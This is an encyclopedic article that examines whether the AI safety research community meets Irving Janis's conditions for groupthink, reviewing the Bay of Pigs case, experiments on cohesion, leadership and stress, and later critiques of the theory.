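# Structural conditions for groupthink in the AI safety research community

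## Janis's theory of groupthink and the AI safety community

Groupthink is a failure of collective judgment in which the members of a cohesive group put agreement among themselves ahead of a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale University, introduced the idea in a 1971 magazine article and developed it into a theory in a 1972 book, which he revised in 1982. He listed conditions, both in a group and in its situation, that he thought make the failure more likely. The AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and organisations that work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), seems at first sight prone to groupthink because it is young, many of its members know one another socially, and many of them think the stakes are extremely high. Evidence that the community meets Janis's conditions is not by itself evidence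 that it has made bad decisions, because a group can meet all of them and still think clearly.

### The causal sequence

Janis begins *Groupthink* with a question President John F. Kennedy asked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba: "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis thought stupidity could not be the explanation, because Kennedy's advisers were among the ablest people ever to serve an American government. He read hundreds of documents on that decision and on three others that ended badly: the failure to prepare for the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalations of the Korean and Vietnam wars. For contrast, he studied two decisions that went well, the Marshall Plan for the recovery of Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

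Janis derived a five-step sequence from these cases. Antecedent conditions, which exist before anything has gone wrong, lead to concurrence-seeking, a pull toward agreement. Concurrence-seeking appears as a set of symptoms. These symptoms accompany defects in how the group makes decisions, and those defects make a poor outcome more likely, though not certain, since a careless group may be lucky.

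Janis thought that concurrence-seeking comes from an inner reluctance to spoil the group's unity rather than from fear of punishment. People in a close group feel accepted, so they have less reason to be afraid of speaking out, but their reluctance is strong enough that they come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Stress makes this worse, because people who share responsibility for a grave decision bolster one another's confidence. If Janis is right, asking the members of a group whether they feel free to disagree is a weak test for groupthink, because those most affected by it would sincerely answer yes.

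*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) lists eight symptoms of groupthink under the three categories Janis used in 1982. The first is overrating the group, whose members believe it is invulnerable and never doubt its morality. The second is closed-mindedness, in which members collectively explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of opponents. The third is pressure toward uniformity. Members censor themselves, take silence as agreement, pressure dissenters, and sometimes appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest. The decision itself also has defects. The group considers too few alternatives and objectives, does not examine the risks of its preferred option, and does not reconsider the options it rejected. It also searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its preference, and makes no plan for setbacks.

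### The antecedent conditions

Janis put cohesion first among the conditions for groupthink. By cohesion he mostly meant amiability and esprit de corps, which draw people to a group because they like the other members and enjoy their company. Later researchers call this social-emotional cohesion to distinguish it from task cohesion, which comes from a shared commitment to the work. In *Groupthink*, a critical review of the idea, Aldag (2022) describes moderate to high cohesion in Janis's theory as necessary but not sufficient for groupthink.

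Four of these are structural faults in how the group is organised. Insulation is a lack of contact with qualified outsiders who could criticise the group's judgments. Lack of impartial leadership means that the leader promotes a favourite answer instead of drawing out alternatives. Lack of methodical procedures means that no norm requires the group to search for options and weigh them in an orderly way. Homogeneity means that members share a social background and an ideology, so they are likely to overlook the same things.

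The remaining conditions belong to what Janis called a provocative situation. One is high stress from an external threat, with little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. The other is a temporary loss of self-esteem caused by a recent failure, a task that seems too hard, or a moral dilemma in which no choice seems right. Aldag explains their role by distinguishing "cold" thinking about routine problems from "hot" thinking about vital ones. Under hot conditions, people protect themselves from distress by searching less, forgetting selectively and twisting the meaning of warnings.

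*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) shows that Janis built the list in stages. His 1972 version included only cohesion, insulation, biased leadership and the lack of procedures. He later inferred homogeneity and high stress from the Nixon administration's Watergate cover-up, and then added low self-esteem, which he had not found in that case. The items therefore do not all have the same support. Because Janis drew much of the list from the fiascos it explains, those fiascos cannot also be used to test it.

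### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had accepted the assumptions that obsolete bombers could knock out Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that his army was too weak to dislodge the exiles, and that he could not put down an uprising in support of them. All three assumptions were wrong, and according to Janis, none of the advisers had questioned the CIA's planners about them.

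His account shows each of the conditions. The members were colleagues who respected one another and worked under the strain of a risky, secret operation. Three senior officials outside the group had strong objections, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass them on. Janis counts this as mindguarding, a symptom of groupthink, but it also kept the group insulated, which is a condition, and the two are hard to separate in a single case. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else in the room, but his leadership was still partial because he let the CIA's men rebut each doubt before another member could take it up. When Senator William Fulbright came by invitation to state his misgivings, Kennedy heard him out and moved to the next item on the agenda. No procedure required the group to handle these doubts differently.

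Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, had set out his objections in a strong memorandum but barely voiced them in the meetings. At a birthday party, the president's brother Robert privately told him not to push any further because the president had made up his mind. At the most important meeting, President Kennedy asked the members one by one for their vote but skipped Schlesinger, who he knew had serious doubts. The unanimity was also an illusion because Kennedy, Rusk and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, held widely differing assumptions about the plan, which never came out in the discussion.

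Janis thought that nearly the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis well eighteen months later, after Kennedy had changed how they worked. He drew his advice for preventing groupthink from this case and the Marshall Plan. It includes giving every member the job of critic, keeping the leader's preferences out of the opening discussion, bringing in outside experts, and splitting the group into subgroups under different chairmen. The comparison is useful because the members and their backgrounds hardly changed, while the way the group was led and run did. But it is only one comparison, and the group also had a recent humiliation to learn from.

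Esser describes a 1989 reanalysis in which the psychologist Clark McCauley read both episodes differently. McCauley argued that the missile crisis involved two decisions. He attributed the first, a hasty agreement that the response must be military, to groupthink, but considered the later choice of a naval blockade careful. He also concluded that some members had gone along with the Bay of Pigs plan in public without being persuaded in private. This fits Schlesinger's account better than Janis's view that members sincerely believed in the plan does, so fear of speaking up may belong in the theory after all.

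### What a diagnosis requires

Janis's standard for groupthink was much stricter than current usage, since people now apply the word to almost any group that agreed and turned out to be wrong. In a 1989 book, which Aldag quotes, he wrote that a few symptoms are not enough. An investigator has to look for "practically all the symptoms" and establish that the antecedent conditions and the defects in decision-making were also present. In Watergate, which he considered his best example, he found seven of the eight symptoms, all seven defects, and every condition except low self-esteem.

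Researchers disagree about whether a case must show every symptom to count as groupthink. Aldag and Fuller insist on the full set, and count a study that finds only some of the symptoms as evidence against the theory. Esser prefers to treat groupthink as a syndrome, recognised from the overall pattern, and points out that a group with no enemy cannot stereotype one. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) distinguish three readings of Janis's conditions for groupthink. On the strict reading, groupthink occurs only when all the conditions are present. On the additive reading, it grows stronger with each condition. On the liberal reading, the result depends on which conditions occur together. Turner and Pratkanis knew of no published study that supported the strict or additive reading, and thought the liberal reading fit the evidence best.

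If the additive reading lacks support, then meeting six of the seven conditions does not put a community six-sevenths of the way to groupthink. Esser cites the example of the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. Neck and Moorhead studied the case in 1992 and found five of the seven conditions but no symptoms of groupthink, which they credited to the jury's methodical procedures. Experiments have also supported some of the conditions much better than others.

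### The AI safety community

The present community grew from a few small circles. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher and writer, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and is based in Berkeley, California. The institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. In the following years, Yudkowsky came to believe that an AI much more intelligent than people would by default pursue goals that are disastrous for them, and that nobody knew how to prevent this. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum on how to reason better. The rationalist community, a network of people concerned with both good reasoning and AI risk, formed around it.

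The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI to a wide public. Oxford was also an early home of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists decided that reducing the risk from AI was among the best uses of money and careers. They provided much of the young field's funding, mainly through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

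From there the work spread to several kinds of institution. The companies that build the most advanced systems, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, employ their own safety researchers. Stuart Russell set up a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Independent groups include Redwood Research and METR in Berkeley and Apollo Research, which began in London. The British government opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the United States created a similar body. The field has grown sharply since 2022 but remains geographically concentrated, with the San Francisco Bay Area as its main hub and London as another.

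*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that overlapping circles have merged into a single "epistemic community" that shares ways of producing knowledge as well as a cause. It traces the community's foundations to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Community-building and research reinforce each other through channels such as web forums, career advice and forecasting. This description fits the older core well, but is much less accurate for a company engineer or civil servant who took up the subject last year and has never opened LessWrong. Counting only the core therefore makes the group look more uniform than counting everyone paid to work on the problem.

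### Whether a field can have groupthink

Janis studied small groups that met, deliberated and made decisions together. He expected the same symptoms in business, industry and "any other field where small, cohesive groups make the decisions". A research field doesn't fit that description, because it has no chairman and its members don't meet as one body or vote on what to believe. Rose cites a study of the 1999 baseball umpires' strike that treated groupthink as possible in larger groups, but the umpires, unlike a research field, had a common decision to make.

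The philosopher of science Miriam Solomon argued in 2006 that group deliberation harms science because it so often leads to groupthink and the suppression of dissent. *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork* considers this too sweeping and tests it against how small research teams work. *Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation* (2014) goes further, arguing that consensus in a scientific specialty does not come from deliberation. The concern about groupthink therefore applies to teams rather than specialties. The danger is greatest when a team has to come up with alternatives, which members are better off doing alone, and smaller when it compares existing proposals.

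In AI safety, the theory applies most readily to grant panels, organisations' leadership and research teams. A grant panel is small and repeatedly chooses among definite alternatives. If it seldom learns what became of the projects it rejected, one of the defects Janis described is built into its process. An organisation's leadership most closely resembles Kennedy and his advisers, for instance when executives decide whether to release a new model under pressure from competitors and with much of the information confidential. A research team choosing its next line of work faces less urgency, but alternatives matter most at that stage.

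Applying the concept of groupthink to the whole field requires more assumptions. Members must feel that they belong to one group, and must care enough about the approval of people they may never have met to let it influence their judgment. Forum threads, conferences and shared offices must serve the same function as a meeting, showing everyone which view prevails and what happens to people who dissent. A few well-known writers and funders must fill the role of the leader. Individuals' separate choices must also add up to something like a decision, such as a heavy concentration on one line of research, which an observer can compare with the neglected alternatives. None of these assumptions is unreasonable, but any of them could be false.

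Agreement also has other causes. *Should there be a community around EA?*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises the concern that people's wish to keep their friends may outweigh their wish to find the truth, and that it would be inconvenient to stop believing in AI risk just after receiving a grant to work on it. It also acknowledges that groupthink is hard to distinguish from convergence, in which people agree because the arguments are good. Selection may also produce agreement. *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* criticises effective altruists for preferring to work with people who share their values, which saves effort in the short run but creates blind spots later. An organisation that hires only people who already agree would meet the condition of homogeneity, but its agreement would not come from concurrence-seeking, because nobody would have held back a doubt.

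Most of these difficulties do not arise if the claim is only that the field supplies some of the conditions for any groupthink that occurs in particular small groups. Panels, leaderships and teams in AI safety draw many of their members from the same pool. If that pool is uniform or cut off from outside critics, each group is homogeneous or insulated from the start. Critics and some members of the community see a counterpart there to each item on Janis's list. The right-hand column gives the setting in which each would act most directly.

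| Antecedent condition | Feature of the community said to meet it | Where it would act |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Friendships that may outweigh the search for truth, the worry in *Should there be a community around EA?* | Research teams |
| Insulation | Forums, institutes and career paths of the community's own, apart from mainstream machine learning | Research teams, grant panels |
| Lack of impartial leadership | A few founders and large funders whose opinions everyone knows in advance | Grant panels, leaderships |
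| Lack of methodical procedures | Forum posts and informal judgment in places where other sciences rely on peer review | Grant panels, research teams |
| Homogeneity | The preference for like-minded colleagues that *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* criticises | All three |
| High stress from an external threat | Fear of catastrophe, joined to short timelines, the belief that AI able to match or exceed people at most work is only a few years away | Leaderships |
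| Recent failure | The collapse in 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed AI safety work | Grant panels, leaderships |
| A task that seems too hard | The belief that nobody yet knows how to make an AI more capable than people safe | Research teams |
| Moral dilemma | The choice whether to work for the companies that build the systems one fears | Leaderships, research teams |

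## Experiments on cohesion, leadership and group decisions

Finding Janis's conditions in the AI safety community would matter little if those conditions did no harm. Psychologists have used two methods to test whether they do. In laboratory experiments, they assemble small teams, vary one or two of the conditions, and record how the teams discuss a problem. In archival studies, they code accounts of historical decisions and look for what distinguishes the bad ones. Both kinds of study are scarce. Esser reviewed only eleven laboratory studies from the theory's first 25 years, and nearly all used different tasks. Turner and Pratkanis attribute this partly to the number of variables in the theory, because testing them together in a controlled experiment would take a great many groups.

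### Leaders who press for their own solution

Matie Flowers published an early laboratory test of Janis's theory in 1977. Her teams of undergraduates played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. To vary cohesion, she made up some teams of friends and others of strangers. She trained the leaders either to invite discussion or to push for their own solution and a unanimous vote. Each member also held facts that the others lacked, so she could count how many the team mentioned. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the facts. Friendship made no difference. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) quotes her suggestion that the theory might have to drop cohesion as a critical variable.

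Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment had a similar design. She asked teams of college students to rank six employees in the order a company should lay them off. Her cohesive teams had already worked together on class projects. Teams whose leaders announced a preference early proposed and discussed fewer solutions, and they tended to adopt the leader's. Esser reports that their members privately agreed with that solution less than members of the other teams did. They had gone along without being convinced, as McCauley thought participants in the Bay of Pigs decision had.

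Two more experiments had similar results. In 1982 Fodor and Smith picked leaders by personality test and found that groups whose leaders had a strong need for power shared less information and considered fewer proposals. *Testing the groupthink model* reports that groups with leaders who promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Groups of people prone to conform did no worse than others, so in that experiment the leader's conduct mattered more than the members' temperament. Esser attributes the same design and nearly the same results to a 1994 study by Richardson, so the two are probably the same experiment. The exception is a 1986 study by Moorhead and Montanari of business students competing in a management simulation. Leaders who promoted a solution discouraged dissent in that study too, but their teams considered more alternatives.

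These results concern the discussion and do not show whether the decisions were any worse. Flowers did not measure the quality of her teams' decisions, and Leana's layoff problem has no expert ranking to judge the answers against. Esser's summary of the experiments lists no effect of leadership style on decision quality. Aldag and Fuller add that the finding is partly true by definition, because a group whose leader does not allow open exploration of alternatives will survey them incompletely. Their objection has less force against the counts of facts, because the other members kept what they knew to themselves, which the definition of a directive leader does not require.

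### Cohesion in the laboratory

The evidence on cohesion is much weaker, although Janis thought it the most important condition. Flowers found no effect of cohesion, and neither did Fodor and Smith, who tried to create it by offering a reward to the best group. Leana's only significant result on self-censorship went against the theory, since members of her less cohesive teams held back more information. In 1978, John Courtright told some groups of first-year students that the experimenters had matched them for compatibility, and others that they would probably not like one another. He then asked them how the University of Iowa should recruit students. The cohesive groups disagreed less only when he had also told them that time was short and cooperation necessary. Even then, he found no significant difference in the quality of the groups' proposals.

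Moorhead and Montanari used questionnaires to estimate the links between the conditions for groupthink, its symptoms and the quality of decisions. Members of cohesive teams censored themselves less and considered more alternatives, contrary to Janis's predictions. The two main reviews disagree about the effect on dissent, with Aldag and Fuller reporting that cohesion increased it and Esser reporting that cohesive groups discouraged it. The confusion may come from the questionnaire, which measured how much dissent was discouraged, so a high score meant less dissent.

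Callaway and Esser's *Effects of Cohesiveness and Problem-Solving Procedures on Group Decision Making* (1984) reports the experiment most favourable to Janis. To vary cohesion, they told groups of psychology students that their attitudes did or did not match. They also gave some groups a procedure for reaching a decision. One task was to rank the items left after a fire at sea by their value for survival, which the experimenters could score against an expert ranking. They found no significant effects at first, then sorted the groups again by how cohesive the members had said they were. Groups of intermediate cohesion made the best decisions, while highly cohesive groups without a procedure tended to make the worst and disagreed least.

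This fits the theory well, but the experimenters regrouped the data after the planned analysis had failed, which makes a chance result more likely. Members who had just finished an easy discussion may also have called their group cohesive for that reason, in which case the lack of disagreement produced the reports of cohesion, rather than the reverse. The result also held for only one of the two tasks. The other was a horse-trading puzzle with a single answer that is obvious once somebody sees it, and the experimenters concluded that such a puzzle is a poor test because it needs hardly any discussion.

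In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues tried to make students feel part of a group by giving them a group label and having them discuss what they had in common. Cohesive groups made poor decisions when the experimenters also threatened their members' self-esteem. But groups with neither cohesion nor a threat made equally poor decisions, which Janis's theory does not predict.

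In 1994 Brian Mullen and three colleagues statistically combined the results of nine laboratory studies in a meta-analysis and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Esser reports that cohesion may go with worse decisions when it rests on liking between members and the group is large, but not when it rests on commitment to the task or pride in the group. The near-zero average could therefore combine a harmful kind of cohesion with a harmless one. This possibility is worth investigating, but nine studies are too few to establish it once they are divided into subgroups.

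### Friendship and commitment to the task

Paul Bernthal and Chester Insko tested that possibility directly in *Cohesiveness without Groupthink* (1993). They varied social-emotional cohesion and task cohesion separately and measured how much members perceived symptoms of groupthink in their own group. Members perceived the fewest symptoms when task cohesion was high and social-emotional cohesion was low. This result fits wider research on group performance, in which commitment to the task helps and liking between members contributes little. However, the study relies on members' perceptions, which are a poor guide if people affected by groupthink agree as sincerely as Janis thought.

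The usual explanation for the difference is that objecting puts a friendship at risk, whereas commitment to the work gives people a reason to object. Suppose four people are building a test for whether an AI model hides dangerous abilities from its evaluators. They share a house and spend their weekends together, but most see the project as a stopgap before their next job. One of them, Ravi, notices that the test's results may depend only on the length of the model's answers. Another, Lena, has spent three months on the method.

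Ravi will speak up if the chance that his objection improves the test, multiplied by how much he values the improvement, is greater than his reluctance to upset Lena. Suppose the chance is one half, he values a sound test at 4, and his reluctance is 3. The expected benefit of speaking is only 2, so he keeps quiet and the team publishes a faulty test. If the same four people hardly knew one another but were convinced that lives depended on the test, he might value a sound test at 10, and his reluctance to cause an awkward meeting might be 1. The expected benefit would then be 5, and he would raise the problem at once.

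The numbers are arbitrary, but they can also illustrate the case where both kinds of cohesion are high. Ravi then gains 5 and loses 3 by speaking, so he still speaks, though the margin is smaller. This case is probably the most relevant to AI safety, where many colleagues are friends and also believe strongly in the cause. Commitment to the task also encourages only some objections. It gives Ravi a reason to say that the test is faulty, but much less reason to say that the whole project rests on a mistake, since that would threaten the purpose he shares with the others.

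The weak point in this account is its assumption that dissent is riskier among friends. People who trust one another may find it easier to disagree because they know the friendship will survive. Leana's finding about self-censorship suggests this, as does an experiment by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale in *Group composition and decision making*, which asked small groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. When every member had the same evidence, groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed. When each member held clues that nobody else had, groups wholly or mostly of people who knew one another did better, because they pooled what they knew while strangers only added up their opinions. A research team usually resembles the second situation, since its members know different things.

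### Procedures and insulation

Experiments on decision procedures give Janis more support, though less than those on leadership. In experiments by Callaway and Esser and by Courtright, groups did worse or disagreed less when cohesion was high and the procedure was poor. Esser also cites a 1993 study by Kameda and Sugimori, in which groups that had to reach unanimity made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. However, a 1985 experiment by Callaway, Marriott and Esser found that a set procedure made groups take longer without improving their decisions.

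The procedures also differ so much that they hardly amount to one condition, since a voting rule, an instruction to cooperate and a method for working through a problem may each affect a group differently. In 1991, Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld studied accountability by asking students to play prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot. Students who expected to answer for the decision found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A follow-up a year later found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women.

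Of the experiments Esser reviewed, only Moorhead and Montanari's 1986 study dealt with insulation. Insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which he did not predict. None of the eleven studies varied how alike members were in background and ideology, so research on diverse teams has to come from outside the groupthink literature.

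### Tests on historical decisions

Archival studies examine real groups facing real consequences. Philip Tetlock and four colleagues published the most thorough one in 1992, and Esser describes it in detail. Tetlock's team studied Janis's seven cases and three more that he had named as likely examples. For each case, judges used a Q-sort, ranking a set of statements about the group from most to least characteristic, from the point of view of historians who had written about the case. The team then compared each result with the patterns expected for a perfect example of groupthink, for careful decisions and for other kinds of failure.

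The comparison confirmed Janis's sorting of his seven cases and also classed Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. Two American military rescues did not fit the groupthink pattern: the 1975 rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and the failed 1980 attempt to free hostages in Iran. A group can therefore fail without groupthink, as Janis had acknowledged.

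Tetlock and his colleagues next estimated how strongly each part of the theory predicted the one after it. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking, which was strongly linked to the symptoms and, through them, to defective decision-making. Cohesion and the provocative situation were only weakly linked to concurrence-seeking, and the researchers proposed a simpler theory without either. Because they combined the structural faults into one measure, their result cannot show which fault accounts for the link. Janis had also already used seven of the ten cases, and the historians who described them knew how each had ended.

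In his 1989 reanalysis of eight decisions, McCauley considered the faults separately and found that insulation, promotional leadership and homogeneity best predicted groupthink. He could not test cohesion or outside threat, because both were present in all eight decisions. Aldag and Fuller counted the other six conditions on his list and found them in 21 of 36 possible instances (58 per cent) in the six groupthink decisions, and in 5 of 12 (42 per cent) in the two good decisions. Without Watergate, the groupthink figure falls to 50 per cent. So even the better predictors distinguish groupthink from good decisions much less sharply than Janis's narratives suggest.

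One archival study examined whether poor discussion leads to poor outcomes, which the leadership experiments did not test. Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for seven defects in how American presidents and their advisers reached a decision. The more defects a decision had, the worse the result was for American interests and the more the conflict grew. Hindsight could bias these scores, because people who know that a decision failed tend to infer that the process was bad. The researchers reduced this problem by scoring process and outcome independently, but anyone scoring a famous crisis is likely to know how it turned out.

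### The critique by Aldag and Fuller

Aldag and Fuller concluded from this record that the full theory had little support. No study had tested all of it, and none had produced results consistent with it throughout. Questionnaires had also failed to show that the symptoms and defects group together as Janis proposed. Esser's figures from Richardson's study of 284 people support this last point. The questions on each symptom scale did not consistently measure the same thing, so the scales could not reliably show whether a symptom was present. Their reliabilities ranged from .02 to .46, where 1 would mean that answers to the questions on a scale were perfectly consistent and 0 that they were unrelated.

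Their deeper objection is to studying only disasters. An investigator who looks for pressure toward agreement in failures will usually find it, because most groups that reach a decision show some. Without successful decisions for comparison, the investigator cannot tell what caused the failures. Their example is a 1989 study in which Esser and Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the official report on the space shuttle *Challenger* accident. None of the statements concerned cohesion, but those that fitted groupthink outnumbered those that did not by two to one, and their proportion rose in the last 24 hours before the launch. However, any group comes closer to agreement as a deadline approaches, and the coders had no safe launch for comparison.

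Aldag and Fuller also doubted that agreement always comes from a wish for harmony. Members may deliberately support the leader's plan to protect an alliance or their own prospects. The experiments could hardly detect this because, as Flowers herself pointed out, the leaders in her study had no power to reward or punish anyone. Real leaders often do, and a researcher whose next contract depends on the person chairing the meeting has a reason to stay silent that the undergraduates in these studies did not have. Such silence would lead to the same poor discussion as groupthink but would need a different remedy.

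Esser drew a milder conclusion from much the same evidence. He thought it too early to decide whether to keep, change or discard the theory, because psychologists had not agreed on how to produce cohesion or developed reliable measures of many symptoms. Its main value so far, in his view, was the ideas it had prompted. The two reviews disagree less about the findings than about who bears the burden of proof. A theory that researchers have not managed to test properly is little more help than a refuted one in deciding whether the conditions are reliable warning signs in a new case.

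### Whether the conditions are needed at all

Robert Baron took the argument further in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005). He accepted that groups suppress dissent, overrate their own position and settle on an answer too soon, but argued that they do so almost everywhere, including in short laboratory meetings about unimportant questions, where Janis's conditions are absent. He proposed that much milder conditions are enough: members identify with the group, the group has a noticeable norm or preferred opinion, and individuals lack confidence in their own judgment.

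Research on how groups share information supports Baron's view that these faults are common. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups and more than 17,000 people. Groups tended to spend most of their time on information that members already shared, even though the advantage of meeting is learning what only one member knows. They performed better on problems with a correct answer than on those that called for a consensus of opinion, such as choosing which line of research to pursue.

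Baron's argument would also explain why the experiments on cohesion found so little. If nearly all groups seek agreement, a cohesive group and a loose one will both do it, and comparing them will show no difference. Showing that the AI safety community meets Janis's conditions would then be only weak evidence of groupthink, because groups that don't meet them have the same faults. Showing that its members are diverse or hardly know one another would not rule groupthink out either. Critics would need evidence that the community discusses its questions worse than comparable fields do.

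### The objection that the groups were strangers

Defenders of Janis reply that experimenters never created the cohesion he had in mind, because telling students that they will probably like one another is a poor substitute for months of shared work, danger and loyalty. Turner and colleagues held that most experiments had not even made the participants see themselves as a group. Aldag and Fuller, who criticize the theory, agree that student samples and hypothetical decisions are a serious limitation, and note that no experiment had used military strategists, managers or politicians. Janis seems to have agreed, since he cited none of the experiments in his 1989 book.

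The objection is fair, but it isn't enough to defend the theory. Flowers used groups of friends and Leana used students who had worked together, and neither found that cohesion did harm. Leana argued that new groups should be more prone to groupthink because their members are still unsure of their roles and of what they may say, while members of established groups feel secure enough to challenge one another. If so, experiments with strangers exaggerate the danger. The archival studies, which avoid this problem, also found only a weak link with cohesion, though they had hardly any loosely knit groups for comparison.

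The defence also weakens the experimental support for Janis. If groupthink requires cohesion and the laboratory groups had none, then the groups that discussed fewer facts under directive leaders were not showing groupthink, and those experiments are evidence about leadership in any group. That evidence is useful for understanding a grant panel, but it fits Baron's view better than Janis's.

### Reviews since 2020

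Aldag returned to the question in 2022 and thought the lack of research even more noticeable than before. He pointed to a study Won-Woo Park published in 2000, which tested 23 of the theory's predictions by having participants play roles in a decision. The results significantly supported two predictions, were significant in the opposite direction for seven, and showed no clear effect for the other 14. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23, so nine suggests that Park's variables do affect groups, but mostly not as Janis expected. Park concluded that the predictions were partially correct, which Aldag considered far too generous. Aldag does accept that Janis's advice may help new groups that face very stressful decisions.

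Gokhman (2020) describes a different limitation in *Ripening or rotting*, a dissertation on teams that stay together. He points out that research on team decisions relies on single episodes, although most real teams make decisions together repeatedly. A single session cannot show whether members gradually learn to challenge one another or stop doing so. For a research group that has worked together for five years, that change may matter more than how cohesive the group was at the start.

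### How well the evidence supports each condition

The table grades the conditions by these tests. "Good" means that several experiments with different methods agree and the historical cases do not contradict them.

| Condition | Experiments | Historical cases | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of impartial leadership | Four found a narrower discussion, one had mixed results | Among McCauley's best predictors | Good for a poorer discussion, none for a worse final decision |
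| Lack of methodical procedures | Three partly in favour, one without effect on decisions | Strong link, but only in combination with other faults | Moderate |
| Insulation | One, with mixed results | Among McCauley's best predictors | Weak |
| Homogeneity | None in Esser's review | Among McCauley's best predictors | Weak |
| Social-emotional cohesion | Mostly no effect, with a hint of harm in larger groups | Weak link, with few loosely knit groups to compare | Weak |
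| Task cohesion | No sign of harm | Not tested separately | None |
| High stress and low self-esteem | Few, with mixed results | Weak link | Weak |

Friendship among AI safety researchers is therefore poor evidence of bad judgment on its own, although it is the feature outsiders notice first. How team leaders and grant panel chairs run discussions, and whether anything obliges members to consider alternatives, are better grounds for concern.

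## High stakes and short timelines as sources of stress

Janis's high-stress condition requires both a threat and little hope of improving on the leader's answer. It looks like the easiest of his conditions to find in AI safety, since many of the field's researchers think AI could kill everyone, and some expect the danger within ten years. But the lack of hope matters as much as the threat, because people who still expect to find something better have a reason to keep looking.

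### How stress is supposed to affect judgment

Janis worked out the effects of stress more fully with the psychologist Leon Mann in their 1977 book *Decision Making*. In their conflict theory, people facing a serious decision ask themselves four questions, in the order shown in the table below, and the first "no" determines how they behave. The right-hand column applies the theory to AI safety.

| Question | Response if the answer is no | What it might look like in AI safety |
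|---|---|---|
| Is it risky to carry on as before? | Carrying on without further thought | Treating dangerous AI as somebody else's problem |
| Is it risky to switch to the obvious alternative? | Switching without examining it | Joining a popular line of research because colleagues have |
| Is there any hope of a better option? | Defensive avoidance: delaying, leaving the choice to others, or talking up the least bad option | Defending the current research plan because nobody has another |
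| Is there time to look for it? | Hypervigilance: a frantic search that ends with whatever promises quick relief | Changing direction whenever a company releases a new model |

Janis and Mann use the term "vigilant" for people who answer "yes" to all four questions. These people feel moderate stress, enough to make them search carefully, and believe they have time to do it. Too little stress leaves people complacent, and too much makes them avoid the problem or panic.

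Janis regarded groupthink as a collective form of defensive avoidance, so in this theory it comes from losing hope of finding a better option. Short timelines mainly affect whether people think they have enough time to look for one, and a shortage of time leads to panic rather than comfortable agreement. A team that expects AI to overtake people in two years but sees four promising ways to make it safe does not meet Janis's condition for groupthink. A team that expects AI to overtake people in twenty years and believes that only its own approach could work comes much closer.

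The claim that moderate stress is best for decision-making has found little support outside the laboratory. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, surveyed executives at 263 medium-sized manufacturers that had recently opened or expanded a plant or were planning to. Of her four measures of careful thinking, only the number of alternatives considered peaked at moderate stress, and that result was weak. Two others rose steadily with stress, and the fourth was unrelated to it. None of her measures of decision quality was best at moderate stress. Opening or expanding a plant is probably not stressful enough to show the effects of extreme stress, but her results give no reason to assume that a worried group thinks badly.

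### Experiments on threat and time pressure

In experiments by Turner and colleagues, cohesive groups decided poorly under threat, which shows how much the effect of stress depends on the group. Sixty teams of three students had to fix an assembly line for car instrument panels, where work piled up at one ageing man's station. Coders scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers, which the case ruled out, scored 1, and rotating the workers every hour scored 7. To threaten a team, the experimenters pointed a video camera at it and said they would show the tape in training courses if the team worked badly.

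Cohesive teams averaged 3.4 without the threat and 2.39 with it. Teams with little cohesion improved under the threat, from 2.32 to 3.87, so the best solutions in the experiment came, on average, from teams under stress. The drop among cohesive teams was not statistically significant on its own, but a later experiment with 41 cohesive teams found a larger drop, from 3.66 to 2.17.

That later experiment also tested why threat does harm. The experimenters played synthesizer music to some of the threatened teams and told them it would probably spoil their performance, although it had made no difference in a pretest. The teams that heard the music averaged 3.68, as good as the teams that faced no threat. Turner and colleagues concluded that threatened groups try to protect their good opinion of themselves. A group that doubts it can succeed may hold back so that failure can't be blamed on its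 ability, and once it has another excuse, it no longer needs to hold back.

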